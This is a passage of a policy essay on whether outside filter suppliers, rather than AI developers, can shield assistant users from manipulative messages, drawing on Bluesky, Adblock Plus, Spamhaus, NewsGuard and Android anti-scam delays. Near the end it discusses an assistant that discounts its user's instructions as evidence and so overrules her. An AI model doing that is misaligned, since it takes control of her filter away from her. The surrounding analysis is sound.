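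Language models make reading content cheaper than it was for ICRA or Aegis, but moderation services still have to hear complaints, correct labels and deal with angry people. A dispute over conduct and labeling ended Aegis. In *AT Moderation Architecture*, Bryan Newbold, an engineer at Bluesky, wrote that he expected moderation services to be the hardest part of the network to sustain, in both human and financial terms.

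Bluesky largely avoids the privacy question because its posts are public, so an outside labeler can read them without special permission. Keller estimated that on Facebook, a filter supplier limited to public material might miss the content of more than 80% of a user's friends. Bluesky raised a milder form of the problem when it released its interaction data. A tool developer told the researchers that he would rather nobody collected the data, and feared it would be used for personalized advertising.

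An AI assistant's filter always raises the question of whether middleware may see other people's private messages. According to Keller, Fukuyama's answer was that middleware should not see what a user's friends share privately. Applied to email, that rule would leave the consumer association almost nothing to read, since every email the cooperative member receives was written privately by someone else.

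### If leaving is easy

Choice may still work as a check when few people use it. A host whose users can easily leave has a reason to keep its own filter fair, even if few ever leave. Hogg and colleagues make a related argument, that competing services dilute a platform's control over what people see. A small group of users can also help everyone else. If three cooperative members in a hundred run the association's labeler and publish what the default filter hid from them, the other 97 can learn of a slant without installing anything.

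Bluesky's designers made it possible for users to leave without losing touch with the people they know. Users can move their data to another server, or read the same network through another company's app with different built-in moderation. Blacksky raised money for such an app, which would apply Blacksky's own labeler by default, and built a relay that also carries labels from other services, according to the newsletter *Bluesky Report*.

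Leaving Bluesky completely has proved harder. In 2024, 98.9% of users' data was still on Bluesky's own servers. A host faces little pressure from rivals that need its permission to show a post, and Blacksky still depended on Bluesky's AppView after it had its own site. When Bluesky took down one Blacksky user's account, he could no longer see his own posts on Blacksky's site.

Bluesky's number of users rose by nearly 60% in 2025. That growth is consistent with the company behaving well because people could go elsewhere, but also with users paying little attention to moderation. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to see what happened after Bluesky did something that many users disliked and could have escaped by switching apps.

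This kind of discipline also depends on somebody noticing the slant. Bluesky publishes its labels, and the posts it hides usually remain on the network, so Singh and colleagues could check its work. Nobody outside the developer could do the same for an assistant that screens private mail. The developer might let customers leave at any time and still lose none, because they could not see the messages it had withheld.

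### Gardening posts and manipulative ones

Custom feeds are better evidence about the supply of filters than about their quality. They show that thousands of people will build feeds if the tools are simple, that a few products will take most of the audience, and that the builders will struggle to get paid. The same is probably true of filters for AI assistants, except that far fewer people could build one.

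The low number of subscribers is weaker evidence about demand for manipulation filters. Someone who ignores a gardening feed loses little, so she has little reason to look for one. If skilled manipulation became common and harmful, people might make more effort to find protection, as many did with spam filters and antivirus software. An employer could also install a filter for thousands of staff at once. But a reader can't judge a manipulation filter within a minute, as she can a gardening feed, because she doesn't recognise the messages it should have caught.

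Block lists may be the best guide to what people choose when they want protection. Among the most popular lists, Sokoto and colleagues found six that filter by politics, such as "MAGA" and "Far right accounts", with a total of 721,792 subscriptions. Three lists aimed at spammers and content scrapers had 215,746. Those subscribers knew what they were getting and were entitled to it. But a list of political opponents does not protect subscribers from manipulators on their own side, and it removes honest messages from the other side along with the manipulative ones.

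## Do filter suppliers become the new gatekeepers?

The 79 people behind Bluesky's most popular block lists were gatekeepers because they could decide what reached many users. A successful supplier of filters for AI assistants would have similar power over private mail. Whether it would use that power better than the assistant's developer depends a good deal on whom it works for.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, distinguish intermediaries that represent one side, such as lawyers, from those that go between two sides, such as matchmakers. They treat this distinction as a matter of degree, and they also ask whose interests the intermediary advances and how far it determines what the two sides can do with each other. They describe today's large platforms as go-betweens that serve their own interests and largely determine how the two sides deal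 with each other. They want people to have AI agents that act only for the user.

The consumer association that screens the cooperative member's mail is meant to be a representative in this sense. It could stop representing her, or it could stay loyal to her and still gain too much power over everyone who writes to her.

### Paid exceptions in Adblock Plus

Adblock Plus, a browser extension from the German company eyeo, is probably the best-known filter whose maker takes money from companies whose content it filters. It blocks ads with lists of rules that volunteers maintain. In 2011 eyeo added a list of exceptions for what it calls Acceptable Ads, which have to meet published criteria on placement, size and labelling. The exceptions are on by default, though users can switch them off. Most participating companies pay nothing, but by its published terms eyeo charges those that gain more than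 10 million extra ad views a month, usually 30% of the extra revenue. The Financial Times reported in 2015 that Google, Microsoft and Amazon were among those paying.

Eyeo argues that ads from paying companies must still meet the criteria and that websites need some income. Since 2017 a committee with members from outside the company has set the criteria. But the payments could distort the filter even if eyeo applied every criterion honestly, because eyeo earns more when the criteria are loose enough for large advertisers to meet and when users leave the exceptions on.

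Robert Walls and colleagues measured the program in 2015 and found that the list had grown from 9 rules to more than 5,900 in less than four years. Its rules took effect on 59% of the 5,000 most popular websites. They also let ads through on 2.6 million parked domains, which are unused web addresses whose pages hold little besides advertising. Probably few readers would have asked for that exception. Eyeo had become a go-between, still blocking ads for readers but also selling advertisers a way to reach them.

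The publisher Axel Springer sued eyeo. A Cologne appeal court ruled in 2016 that charging for exceptions was an unlawful aggressive practice, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned that ruling in 2018 and found no unfair competition. In July 2025 the Federal Court of Justice sent a separate copyright claim by Springer back to a lower court. Both cases were about harm to publishers, and neither gave readers a right to a filter without paid exceptions.

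Users were better protected by their ability to switch blockers. The free rival uBlock Origin sells no exceptions, and installing it took about a minute, at least until Chrome changed its extension system and dropped the full version. Users could also see the ads that got through and judge them for themselves.

An assistant's filter would lack that second protection. Suppose the builder who wants the cooperative's garden pays the association to put his letters on a list of "acceptable persuasion". To qualify, a letter must name its sender, disclose the sender's interest and set no deadline. These criteria are sensible, and his letters meet them. The neighbours who oppose the sale can't afford the fee, so their letters go through the ordinary filter, which holds back the angrier ones. The member would recognise an advertisement, but she couldn't tell from the builder's letters that he had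 paid to get them through.

### Lists that everybody copies

A supplier can also gain power because other filters rely on its judgments, as email shows. A mail server can check whether a sender's internet address is on a blocklist and refuse the message if it is. Spamhaus, a non-profit founded in 1998, publishes the best-known blocklists and says they protect billions of mailboxes. It doesn't block anything itself, and any mail provider can ignore its lists, but so many providers follow them that a listed sender immediately loses the ability to email much of the world.

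Spamhaus used this as leverage in 2007. It had asked nic.at, the registry for Austrian domain names, to cancel some that criminals were using to impersonate banks. The registry refused, saying Austrian law required proof that the owners had registered under false identities. Spamhaus then put the registry's mail server on its blocklist for several days. It was probably right about the criminals, and the registry eventually shut the domains down. Still, providers that had adopted the list to stop spam ended up blocking the registry's mail on Spamhaus's behalf in a dispute about Austrian law.

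Neglect can do as much damage as misuse. ORDB, another blocklist, closed in December 2006, but many mail servers kept querying it. In March 2008 its operators began answering every query with "listed" to make the remaining users stop, and servers whose administrators had forgotten about the list rejected all their incoming mail.

Email engineers have at least taken a firm position against blocklists charging the senders they block. A 2012 guide to running blocklists from the Internet Research Task Force, which studies the internet's long-term development, accepts that a list may charge the providers who use it. But it forbids charging senders for removal or faster handling, because this comes close to a protection racket. Spamhaus removes senders for free, but UCEPROTECT, a less widely used list, has sold faster removal. The guide has no legal force, so the main penalty for ignoring it is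 that mail providers may stop using the list.

Blocklists also matter on Mastodon, a social network of thousands of independently run servers. A server's moderators can't control what people post on other servers, but they can block those servers entirely. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* that a user loses a large part of the network if their server blocks the most popular servers, or if those servers block the user. Many moderators import a shared blocklist to save work.

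Zhang and colleagues studied five widely used lists and interviewed 12 moderators. The lists differed considerably in purpose, openness and criteria for including a server. Some list makers looked for broad agreement among servers, while others chose entries by hand or by the severity of the offence. The moderators worried about blocking servers wrongly. The improvements they wanted included evidence for each entry and a way to import only certain categories, so that a server could block spammers without adopting someone else's view of acceptable politics.

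Lists based on agreement can count the same judgment more than once. Suppose a list adds any server that five of seven trusted servers have blocked. Five blocks are fairly strong evidence if the people running those servers decided separately, but if four of them imported the fifth's decision, the list counts one person's opinion five times. Every server that then imports the list makes the agreement look broader. Filters for assistants could have the same problem if suppliers exchanged lists of manipulative senders.

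In both of these cases, a mail administrator or a moderator picks the list, rather than the person who receives the messages. When an email is refused, the sender usually gets a notice, often with the name of the list, so he can complain, but the intended recipient usually isn't told.

### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

NewsGuard, a news rater and Fukuyama's one working example of middleware, has not sold exceptions or hidden its standards. It rates sites on nine disclosed criteria, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute* (2026). Readers pay $4.95 a month, but according to WTOP News' *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026), much of its income comes from firms that advise advertisers on which sites could harm their brands, and from AI companies looking for sources they can trust.

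NewsGuard gave the website of Newsmax, a television network friendly to Donald Trump, 20 points out of 100. A Newsmax spokesman told WTOP News that Steven Brill, a Democratic donor, had started NewsGuard to deprive conservative media of advertising. NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical and that outlets across the political spectrum have criticised it or sued over low ratings.

In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, now chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, accused NewsGuard of leading advertising boycotts to censor conservative speech. In May 2025 the FTC demanded records of nearly everything the company had done since its founding in 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, then sued in February 2026, claiming that the FTC was violating its rights to free speech and to protection from unreasonable searches. In its complaint,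 NewsGuard (2026) called the antitrust investigation a guise for punishing a news organisation. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* gives the chronology.

The FTC's orders against NewsGuard's customers may do more lasting harm than the demand for documents. In 2025 the FTC allowed two large advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, to merge on conditions. The first version of the conditions barred the merged company from considering a publisher's political views when it bought advertising space, unless a client told it to. The final version also covered views about the veracity of news reporting, according to MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions*. In April 2026 the FTC and eight states settled with three more agencies. According to an FTC announcement about another agency, Havas, all of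 the industry's "Big Six" are now under such orders.

The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to Dentsu US, Inc* (2026) bars Dentsu for ten years from directing advertising according to a third party's journalistic standards. A client can still order a list of publishers to avoid, even one based on such standards, but Dentsu may not offer that list to anyone else. Dentsu, which admitted no wrongdoing, must also report how often each publisher appears on lists that clients have ordered on grounds of political ideology.

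The regulators have a serious argument. They allege that from 2018 the largest agencies colluded through trade associations on a common "Brand Safety Floor" (Nebraska Attorney General's Office, *Nebraska Joins FTC and Coalition of States to Restore Competition*, 2026). If that is true, a publisher that failed the common standard had no rival agency to turn to, which is the danger of a shared list. An order that only broke up the agreement and left each client free to choose might be seen as a defence of middleware, but the Dentsu order also stops Dentsu from deciding independently to rely on outside journalistic ratings. Clients who want NewsGuard's advice must now think to ask for it, which many may not do because few customers change a default.

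The FTC withdrew its demand for documents in mid-April, telling the court that the settlements had resolved its concerns about NewsGuard. NewsGuard answered that the settlements had widened the campaign against it. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the FTC's actions during the case, finding that NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and in August the FTC defended the judge's finding (Perlman, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. No Harm From Dropped NewsGuard Probe*). The appeal judges pressed NewsGuard's lawyer on the same point at an October 6 hearing (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*).

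Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, fought a similar demand more successfully. A judge blocked the demand in August 2025, finding that the FTC had probably acted with "retaliatory animus". The group's president reports in The National Memo's *Fight, Don't Fold* that the FTC later withdrew it and agreed never to issue a similar one. That account comes from the winning side. Still, it suggests that American courts will sometimes protect a supplier from harassment, though blocking a subpoena doesn't bring back lost customers.

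A supplier of filters for AI assistants would probably depend on a few large customers too, such as employers and the developers themselves. A government that disliked the supplier's judgments could impose conditions on those customers, perhaps when one of them needed approval for a merger. It would have much more trouble pressuring thousands of people who each paid a few dollars a month. Governments of any party could use this tactic, and the supplier would have less chance of stopping it in countries with weaker courts.

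### Two filters on one model

Suppose the cooperative member distrusts any single supplier and subscribes to two. Each filter wrongly withholds 10% of sound messages, and her assistant shows her a message unless both withhold it. If the filters make their mistakes independently, she loses

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01,

or 1% of sound messages. If they make identical mistakes, the second filter rescues nothing and she still loses 10%.

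Real filters would fall somewhere between the two. If *r* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical, the share she loses is

0.01 + 0.09*r*.

At a correlation of 0.5 she loses 5.5%, so half the benefit of the second filter has gone.

Under this rule, she will also see every manipulative message that either filter misses. If each misses 10% and their errors are independent, she will see 19% of manipulative messages, nearly twice as many as with one filter. She could have the assistant withhold a message when either filter flags it, but then she would lose 19% of sound messages. It would probably be better to show her the disputed messages with a warning. Out of 1,000 sound messages, two independent filters would disagree about 180 and both wrongly flag only 10. Identical filters would never disagree, and she might well take their agreement as confirmation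 that both were right.

Shared errors are worse when they favour one side. Suppose a model withholds 18% of sound messages against the sale of the garden and 2% of those in favour, which is 10% overall if the two sides write equally often. Using two filters with identical errors from that model doesn't reduce the imbalance. If the second filter has the opposite lean and otherwise errs independently, she loses only the sound messages that both withhold, which is 0.18 × 0.02, or about 0.4%, on each side. So she might do better with two openly partisan filters from opposing camps than with two that describe themselves as neutral and run on the same model.

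She would find it hard to know which kind she had. Most suppliers would have to build on someone else's model, and many would choose the cheapest good one. Filters with different brands and settings could then rely on the same model's judgments without her knowing, and an update to that model could shift them all in the same week.

Buying from different developers helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but larger, more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. The study did not test manipulation, where the correlation could be higher or lower.

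Separate suppliers can also depend on the same distributor. Many open-weight models reach their users through one website, Hugging Face, and most phone users get their software from one of two app stores. The operator of such a repository can remove a filter or list it where few people will look, and an attacker who tampers with a popular file can reach everyone who downloads it. Most Bluesky feeds similarly depended on SkyFeed, which hosted them in 2024. A repository's operator has less control than a closed model's developer, because copies that people have already downloaded keep working.

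### When several small gatekeepers are safer than one

None of this makes the developer's own filter the better choice. The developer can also take money from senders, come under government pressure and make consistent mistakes, and its mistakes affect all its users at once.

Suppose the cooperative has 100 voters, and a slanted filter changes the vote of one in five people who use it. If everybody uses the developer's slanted filter, 20 votes change. If ten suppliers have ten voters each and one supplier's filter is slanted, 2 votes change. The other 90 voters also see messages that the slanted filter withheld, so somebody may notice the slant. But if all ten suppliers run on the same slanted model, 20 votes change again.

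A filter supplier should also be easier to replace than a platform or a whole assistant. Leaving Facebook means losing touch with people who stay, and leaving an assistant means giving up whatever it has learned. Kapoor and colleagues expect the second loss to grow, because an agent that a person has used for years will serve her much better than a new one. Replacing a filter that only scores messages avoids most of these losses. But if the filter learns from her corrections, she will lose what it has learned unless she can transfer those corrections in a form another supplier can use.

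Small suppliers have disadvantages too. Each is another organisation that reads private mail and could leak it, and few could spend months negotiating with a regulator as NewsGuard did. A government would have to pressure ten of them instead of one, though the FTC's orders show that targeting their shared customers may be enough.

The case for middleware therefore depends on people being able to switch easily between several competent suppliers. The supplier must also take no money from those it filters, and it should owe its users a duty of loyalty. The law places this duty on trustees and lawyers, who must put the interests of the people they serve ahead of their own and make no secret profit from the relationship.

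| Case | Cheap to switch? | Several competent suppliers? | No payment from the filtered? | Duty of loyalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adblock Plus | Yes | Yes, though many share the same volunteer lists | No, large advertisers pay | No |
| Spamhaus | Yes for a mail administrator, no for most recipients | Some, few with similar reach | Yes, though UCEPROTECT has sold faster removal | No |
| Mastodon blocklists | Yes for a moderator; a member must change server | Several, of uneven quality and openness | Apparently | No, only informal accountability |
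| NewsGuard | Yes for a reader | A few rivals | Apparently; readers, advertising firms and AI companies pay | No |
| Filters on a shared model | Yes, but the new filter may make the same errors | In name only | Depends on the supplier | None yet |

Switching filters was easy in nearly every case, but often for an administrator or moderator rather than the person whose messages were filtered. NewsGuard came closest to meeting the conditions, but that did not protect it from the FTC. The conditions restrain suppliers from misusing their position, but they do not protect suppliers from a state that objects to how they use it.

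No supplier in the table owed its users a special legal duty of loyalty. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued since the 2010s that companies holding people's personal data should owe them duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company that depends on advertising can't be loyal to its users without betraying its shareholders. That objection is strong against Facebook but much weaker against a consumer association funded by its members, which has no advertisers to please.

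A duty of loyalty would probably have required eyeo to get each reader's informed consent before selling access to her, so the exceptions could not have been on by default. It might have stopped Spamhaus from using its subscribers' servers to pressure the Austrian registry, unless the subscribers had agreed. It would do little about errors shared by filters that use the same model, since a loyal supplier can still make honest mistakes. That would require a separate duty of care, including an obligation to tell customers which model the supplier uses.

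The law would also have to settle who the client is. If the cooperative's board bought the filter for all its members, the supplier might owe its duty of loyalty to the board, which the neighbour accuses in the email of hiding the engineer's report.

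## Can someone who is being manipulated choose a good filter?

Every scheme that lets people pick their own filter is circular, because they have to pick it using the judgement it is meant to protect. If someone has already manipulated a client, a loyal supplier may carry out the manipulator's wishes by doing what the client wants.

Manipulation rarely distorts every judgment a person needs to choose a filter. The cooperative member might believe everything in the neighbour's email about the roof and still know that a consumer association is a better guide than a stranger. She might also have picked her filter last spring, before anyone wanted her signature. But a manipulator can talk her into a bad filter, or she can pick one that flatters what she already believes. She can also sincerely ask for protection against changes in her values and get a filter that keeps out good arguments as well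 as bad ones.

### Scammers who change the settings

Phone scammers often try to weaken a victim's protection before they try to take the money. *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2025* (Kleidermacher, 2025) reports Google's finding that callers try to get people to change default security settings or grant an app extra permissions. Android now blocks some of these actions during a call. The user can't turn off Play Protect, which scans for malicious apps, install an app from outside the official store for the first time, or give an app the accessibility permissions that would let it control her phone. *Google Play Protect cannot be disabled during phone and video calls* (9to5Google, 2025) reports that the block on turning off Play Protect also covers voice and video calls in popular third-party apps.

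A filter against manipulation is open to the same attack. The neighbour could add a line to his email saying that friends of the board run the association's filter, and that the member should switch it off if she wants to see the engineer's report. He could also tell her that the board is sending manipulative emails and that she should block its address. Blocking the address would make her filter stricter, so she might think she was being cautious, and software that checks only for weakened settings might not flag the change.

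Kleidermacher says that Android applies its in-call protections only to conversations with people outside the user's contacts. This spares users a lot of pointless obstruction, but it would not protect them from a manipulative neighbour whose number they saved years ago. Friends and relatives can manipulate people too, and they have more time to do it.

### Filters that agree with their users

A member can choose a bad filter even if nobody deceives her. In the earlier example of ten messages, the slanted filter overrated the messages against the claim and withheld three of them, while an even-handed filter withheld one. Suppose she favours the claim and overrates the same messages by the same amount. If she reads everything both filters withhold, she will think the even-handed one missed two messages and the slanted one withheld exactly the right three. If she chooses by results, she will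 choose the slanted one, so a supplier that wants her subscription has a reason to build it.

Critics of middleware made a broader version of this argument in 2021, when they replied to Fukuyama in the *Journal of Democracy*. Reisman (2021) summarises their replies in *Scholars Reckon with Democracy and Social Media*. Robert Faris and Joan Donovan of Harvard saw some appeal in letting users choose outside algorithms, and suggested hiring thousands of librarians to run them. But they thought Fukuyama had understated how far bad actors manipulate debate, and that these actors might co-opt the new tools. They called the plan "fragmentation by design" and expected it to increase polarisation.

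Nathalie Maréchal, of the watchdog group Ranking Digital Rights, thought filter bubbles people chose for themselves would be just as bad as the existing ones. She blamed targeted advertising for the harm, and objected to paying middleware companies from advertising revenue because that would preserve the incentive to keep people clicking. Dipayan Ghosh and Ramesh Srinivasan also blamed the business model, and wanted privacy law, algorithmic transparency and stronger competition.

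Fukuyama replied that the critics were asking middleware to solve a different problem. He agreed that conspiracy theories and hate speech were the central threat to American democracy. But the First Amendment protects false and hateful speech, so he thought it illegitimate to suppress it with either public or private power. In his view, the proper target of policy was the power of a few companies to amplify such material artificially or to silence particular voices. He conceded that middleware might deepen polarisation "for some parties".

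His answer works well for public debate, but it is less helpful to someone who wants protection. If a member chooses a filter that matches all her prejudices, she is still easy to manipulate, at least for people on her own side.

Hogg and colleagues, who included Fukuyama, took the objection more seriously three years later. They listed it as the most common criticism of middleware and imagined a "QAnon feed" for believers in that conspiracy theory. They also noted that a platform can attach a warning to a false post for everyone, while an outside labeler's warning reaches only its subscribers. Trust in fact-checkers often divides along party lines, so the people most likely to believe the post may be the least likely to subscribe.

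### What people do with the choice

The closest evidence on self-chosen filters is the popularity of political block lists on Bluesky, but nobody compared what users read before and after subscribing to them. Experiments with news provide more evidence about what happens when people see opposing views.

Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, studied regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel. Their sample was 763 people who typically watched about 14 hours of it a week, according to Fortune (2022). They paid a randomly chosen group to watch the rival channel CNN for a month before the 2020 election. They were interested in "partisan coverage filtering", in which a channel selects the stories that favour its side, though every story it runs may be true. This is close to what a slanted filter does.

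PolitiFact reports that after four weeks, the group that watched CNN knew more about Donald Trump's positions and believed less misinformation about Joe Biden. So even committed viewers can learn from material that their usual source leaves out. Discouragingly, the researchers had to pay them to watch it. Broockman told Poynter (2022) that partisan media has power partly because its audience doesn't want to watch anything else.

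*The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) reports a similar result from China, where the state had imposed the filter. Giving students free access to the uncensored internet did not by itself lead them to look up politically sensitive information. Students who were also encouraged to read it for a while kept reading after the encouragement stopped, and their knowledge and attitudes changed substantially. Students newly exposed to the uncensored internet were 42.4% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and 64% more likely to consider studying abroad, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies China.

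The brief concludes that censorship works partly by reducing people's demand for what it hides. If that also holds for AI assistants, a developer's slanted filter would gradually make users less interested in replacing it. The effect would probably be smaller, because an assistant is a much weaker censor than the Chinese state and its users can hear the other side from colleagues or on television.

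Neither experiment let people adjust a filter, so neither can show that control makes people narrower. But they suggest that offering a better filter, or none, will change little for people who are content with what they have.

### Protection from changing one's mind

Suppose the member cares deeply about the cooperative's garden and worries that clever people will wear her down. She tells her assistant to keep out anything designed to make her value the garden less. Another member then writes that he uses a wheelchair, that he hasn't left the third floor since the lift broke, and that the sale would pay for a new one. His letter is honest, but a filter that follows her instruction literally will withhold it because it may well make her value the garden less.

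In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Wei Dai worried that people in a volatile world would ask their AIs to protect them from "value drift", an unwanted change in what they care about. They cannot reliably tell drift from philosophical progress, because both lead a person to views she now rejects. An eighteenth-century slave owner who asked for such protection would have received no abolitionist pamphlets, and he would have thought the filter was working.

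In the same passage, Dai also worried that AI-powered persuasion would drive people mad, or that they would fall under the influence of AI advisers that argue convincingly but reason badly. He argued that a filter can fail in either direction and that nobody yet knows how to avoid both failures, not that people should go without protection.

He also expected one person's filter to affect everyone she talks to, so that moral change would come to depend on what filters let through. A mistake in the filters could then become permanent. Anyone who wanted to improve the filters would have to persuade other people to change theirs, and no one could tell whether that person was trying to help or attacking them, so the same circularity would affect a whole society.

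Christiano granted part of this: a protected civilisation might fail to develop as it would have wanted, and might have to decide which changes counted as undesirable drift. He considered this mostly separate from the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In the meantime, he thought, people could tell their AIs not to treat messages from untrusted sources as evidence about what is good, and could do their moral thinking with carefully chosen material. He was less confident that they would, because they might go on arguing on the internet and instruct their AIs not to protect them from it.

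Requiring a "carefully chosen" filter again raises the question of who chooses it. A more modest rule might be to screen messages by how they persuade, regardless of the conclusion they support. The filter could hold back threats, invented experts and false deadlines from both sides of the garden dispute, but let through a letter about a broken lift even if that letter is the most likely to change her vote. This rule would miss an attacker who patiently selects true and reasonable remarks, though filters may be unable to catch that anyway. It would still prevent her from using the filter to block messages just because they might change her mind.

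### A day's wait

One way to protect the choice of filter is to make it in advance and have any changes take effect only after a delay. Google has built such a delay into Android for a related problem. Android is starting to block apps whose makers have not verified their identity with Google, and people who still want to install them must go through a process Google calls the "advanced flow". Google designed it for cases in which a scammer on the phone threatens the victim with financial ruin or harm to a relative and coaches them through the security warnings.

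The user turns on a developer setting, confirms that nobody is coaching her, and restarts the phone, which cuts off any call or remote access. After one day she confirms the change with her fingerprint, face or PIN, and can then allow such apps for a week or indefinitely. Digital Trends' *The sideloading workaround Google promised months ago is finally rolling out* (2026) says enforcement starts on September 30, 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and in 2027 in the rest of the world. It is too early to tell whether the process prevents fraud. Harper's *It Begins* points out that anyone can skip the wait by connecting the phone to a computer and typing the right commands. However, it would be hard for a scammer to talk a frightened person through those steps.

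A manipulation filter would need a different version of this delay. Android delays only changes that weaken protection, but the neighbour may want the member to block the board, so any change that hides more messages should wait too. A day is also too short in her case. If she agrees on Wednesday evening to switch filters, the change takes effect on Thursday evening, before Friday's vote. A week would have been enough here, but delay works much less well against slow persuasion than against urgency, because a patient manipulator can start a month early.

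A week's delay before a user can switch filters holds her to her earlier choice. That is what she wanted if she chose well, but if a manipulator or the developer's marketing had already influenced her, the delay keeps a bad filter in place. It also gives the current supplier a week to argue that she should stay.

Whoever controls the waiting period also gains power. The campaign Keep Android Open objects that Google's verification rules make users depend on Google's judgement about which software they may trust. It also points out that Google delivers the advanced flow through Google Play Services rather than the operating system. Google can therefore restrict or remove the flow at any time without the user's consent, according to Cybernews' *Users accuse Google of trying to make Android more like iOS*, which reports 318,500 signatures on the campaign's petition. If an assistant's developer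 controlled the waiting period for rival filters, it could likewise lengthen the wait from a day to a month and call the change a safety measure. It would be safer for the member to set the length herself when she first installs the filter, and for the same wait to apply to a switch in either direction.

### Asking somebody else

The member could instead name a friend who has to agree before her filter changes. Suppose one person in five would fall for the neighbour's suggestion. If the friend judges independently, both will fall for it only 4% of the time. But if the friend lives in the same building and received the same email, their errors will be correlated, and the figure could be much closer to 20%. A sister in another city would be a better choice than the member next door, even if the sister knows less about the roof.

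The friend gains a veto over what the member can read. This is risky because many members would name a controlling husband, or an adult child who expects to inherit the flat. Limiting the role would help. The friend could be allowed to delay a change for a few days and explain why, but not to propose changes, read the mail or block a change for good. The member should also be able to replace the friend, after a delay, without the friend's permission.

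These limits suit someone who is usually capable and occasionally under pressure, but not someone whom almost anyone could talk into almost anything. Christiano expected the most easily manipulated people to "drop out" of influencing the future for a while, and perhaps to regain influence later through states that care about their welfare. A guardian would in effect choose the filter for such people, and whether it went well would depend on the guardian.

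### Unfiltered samples

The member's assistant could also occasionally show her a random sample of the messages the filter withheld. This would give her new evidence about whether she chose a good filter, even if she had chosen badly. The assistant could label each message as withheld and hold the sample until the deadlines in the messages had passed, so that a panicky email about Friday's vote would arrive the following Tuesday.

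A small sample of withheld messages is weak evidence that a filter is slanted. Suppose the filter withholds three messages against the claim for every one in favour, as the slanted filter did, and she sees ten of the withheld messages. Eight or more of them will be against the claim about half the time. A filter that withheld equal numbers from each side would produce a sample that lopsided about one time in 18. She would therefore need several samples before she had good reason to switch, and she would have to judge for herself whether the messages should have been withheld. The bias that led her to pick the slanted filter would affect that judgement too, but reading the messages might weaken the bias, as a month of watching CNN did for the Fox viewers.

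Chen and Yang's result suggests that a folder marked "withheld" would not be enough, since most people would never open it. She would have to be sent the samples, at least at first. In an American Economic Association article about the study, Yang concluded that "we need to tell people where to look". But whoever tells people where to look has power over them. A developer that picked the samples could choose ten crude scams every month and leave her very satisfied with its filter. Software outside the filter supplier's control would have to make the random draw.

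### Choosing for officials and staff

An organisation can think more clearly about which filter to choose than a person who has just read an alarming email. It can compare suppliers, take advice and decide months before anyone tries to influence a particular decision. Having an organisation choose matters most for people whose judgement affects many others, such as ministers, judges and central bankers. Google already offers at-risk people, including journalists and elected officials, a setting called Advanced Protection that switches on its strongest defences. Each of them has to decide to use it, whereas a parliament could decide for all its members.

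An organisation that chooses the filter controls what its own people can learn. In the cooperative, the board would pick the filter, and the neighbour's email accuses the board of hiding a report. Blocking the email would protect members from a lie if the accusation is false, but would help the board hide the report if it is true. In a parliament, the majority could choose a filter that treats letters from angry constituents as manipulation, and the opposition would hear from fewer of those constituents. Staff would have even less recourse, since an employer has its own reasons to screen out union organisers, recruiters and journalists.

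Attackers can manipulate organisations too. An attacker who persuades one administrator reaches everyone behind the filter, and the administrator may never learn who is hurt.

For officials, a reasonable compromise would be to have a body that no single party controls approve several filters, and let each official choose among them. Officials could not go below a minimum level of protection against fraud and impersonation, and the filter would have to report every message it withheld, giving at least the sender and subject. The approving body would still have some power, but much less than if it chose a single filter. Employees would need a rule that limits the employer's filter to work mail and lets them use their own filter for everything else.

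### Leaving it to the developer

All these remedies are troublesome, and the developer has some advantages over a worried individual. The neighbour isn't writing to the developer, and the developer can see patterns that she can't. 9to5Google reports that Google's Play Protect scans over 200 billion apps a day and identified more than 13 million new malicious apps from outside Google's store in 2024. No user and few outside suppliers could assemble that knowledge. A developer that watches millions of inboxes would know a lot about which messages lead people to do things they regret.

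A developer might try to correct for the manipulation directly. In a simplified model that Christiano described to Dai, the AI's goal depends on the judgement *X* that its user would reach after ideal reflection. The AI sees only her actual judgement, which it treats as evidence about *X*. If it has all the information the attacker has, he can't push its estimate of *X* in a direction he can predict, because it allows for his influence. Such an AI would give less weight to an instruction to switch filters that came ten minutes after the neighbour's email than to the same instruction on a day with no such email.

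That would break the circle, but only by letting the assistant overrule her. Christiano noted that nobody has a definition of ideal reflection, and that for an AI, deferring to its user is quite different from treating her opinion as evidence. A developer that wanted to keep its own filter in place could always conclude that, on reflection, she would have wanted that too, and she would have no way to prove otherwise.

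The case for letting the developer control the filter is strongest where almost everyone agrees on what counts as harm. Hardly anyone wants malware or a forged bank letter, and the developer loses customers if it lets them through. With political and moral persuasion, the developer's greater knowledge doesn't guarantee fairness. The developer may have a stake in the outcome, and knowing how people change their minds would also help it slant the filter.

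Fukuyama reached a similar division by different reasoning. By July 2021 his group had decided that only the lighter form of middleware was politically feasible. The platforms would keep doing the expensive work of removing pornography, graphic violence and incitement, and middleware would be added on top for political content. He admitted that the border between political content and the rest was "fraught", since Americans had politicised even sports and masks.

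The neighbour's email has parts on both sides of that border. The request for a signature that night looks like fraud, and the developer's filter is probably best placed to catch it. The claim that the board is hiding a report belongs to a dispute over how the cooperative is run, and the member has good reason not to leave that to the developer. A filter could hold back the form and deliver the accusation, but she would need to know that it followed this rule.

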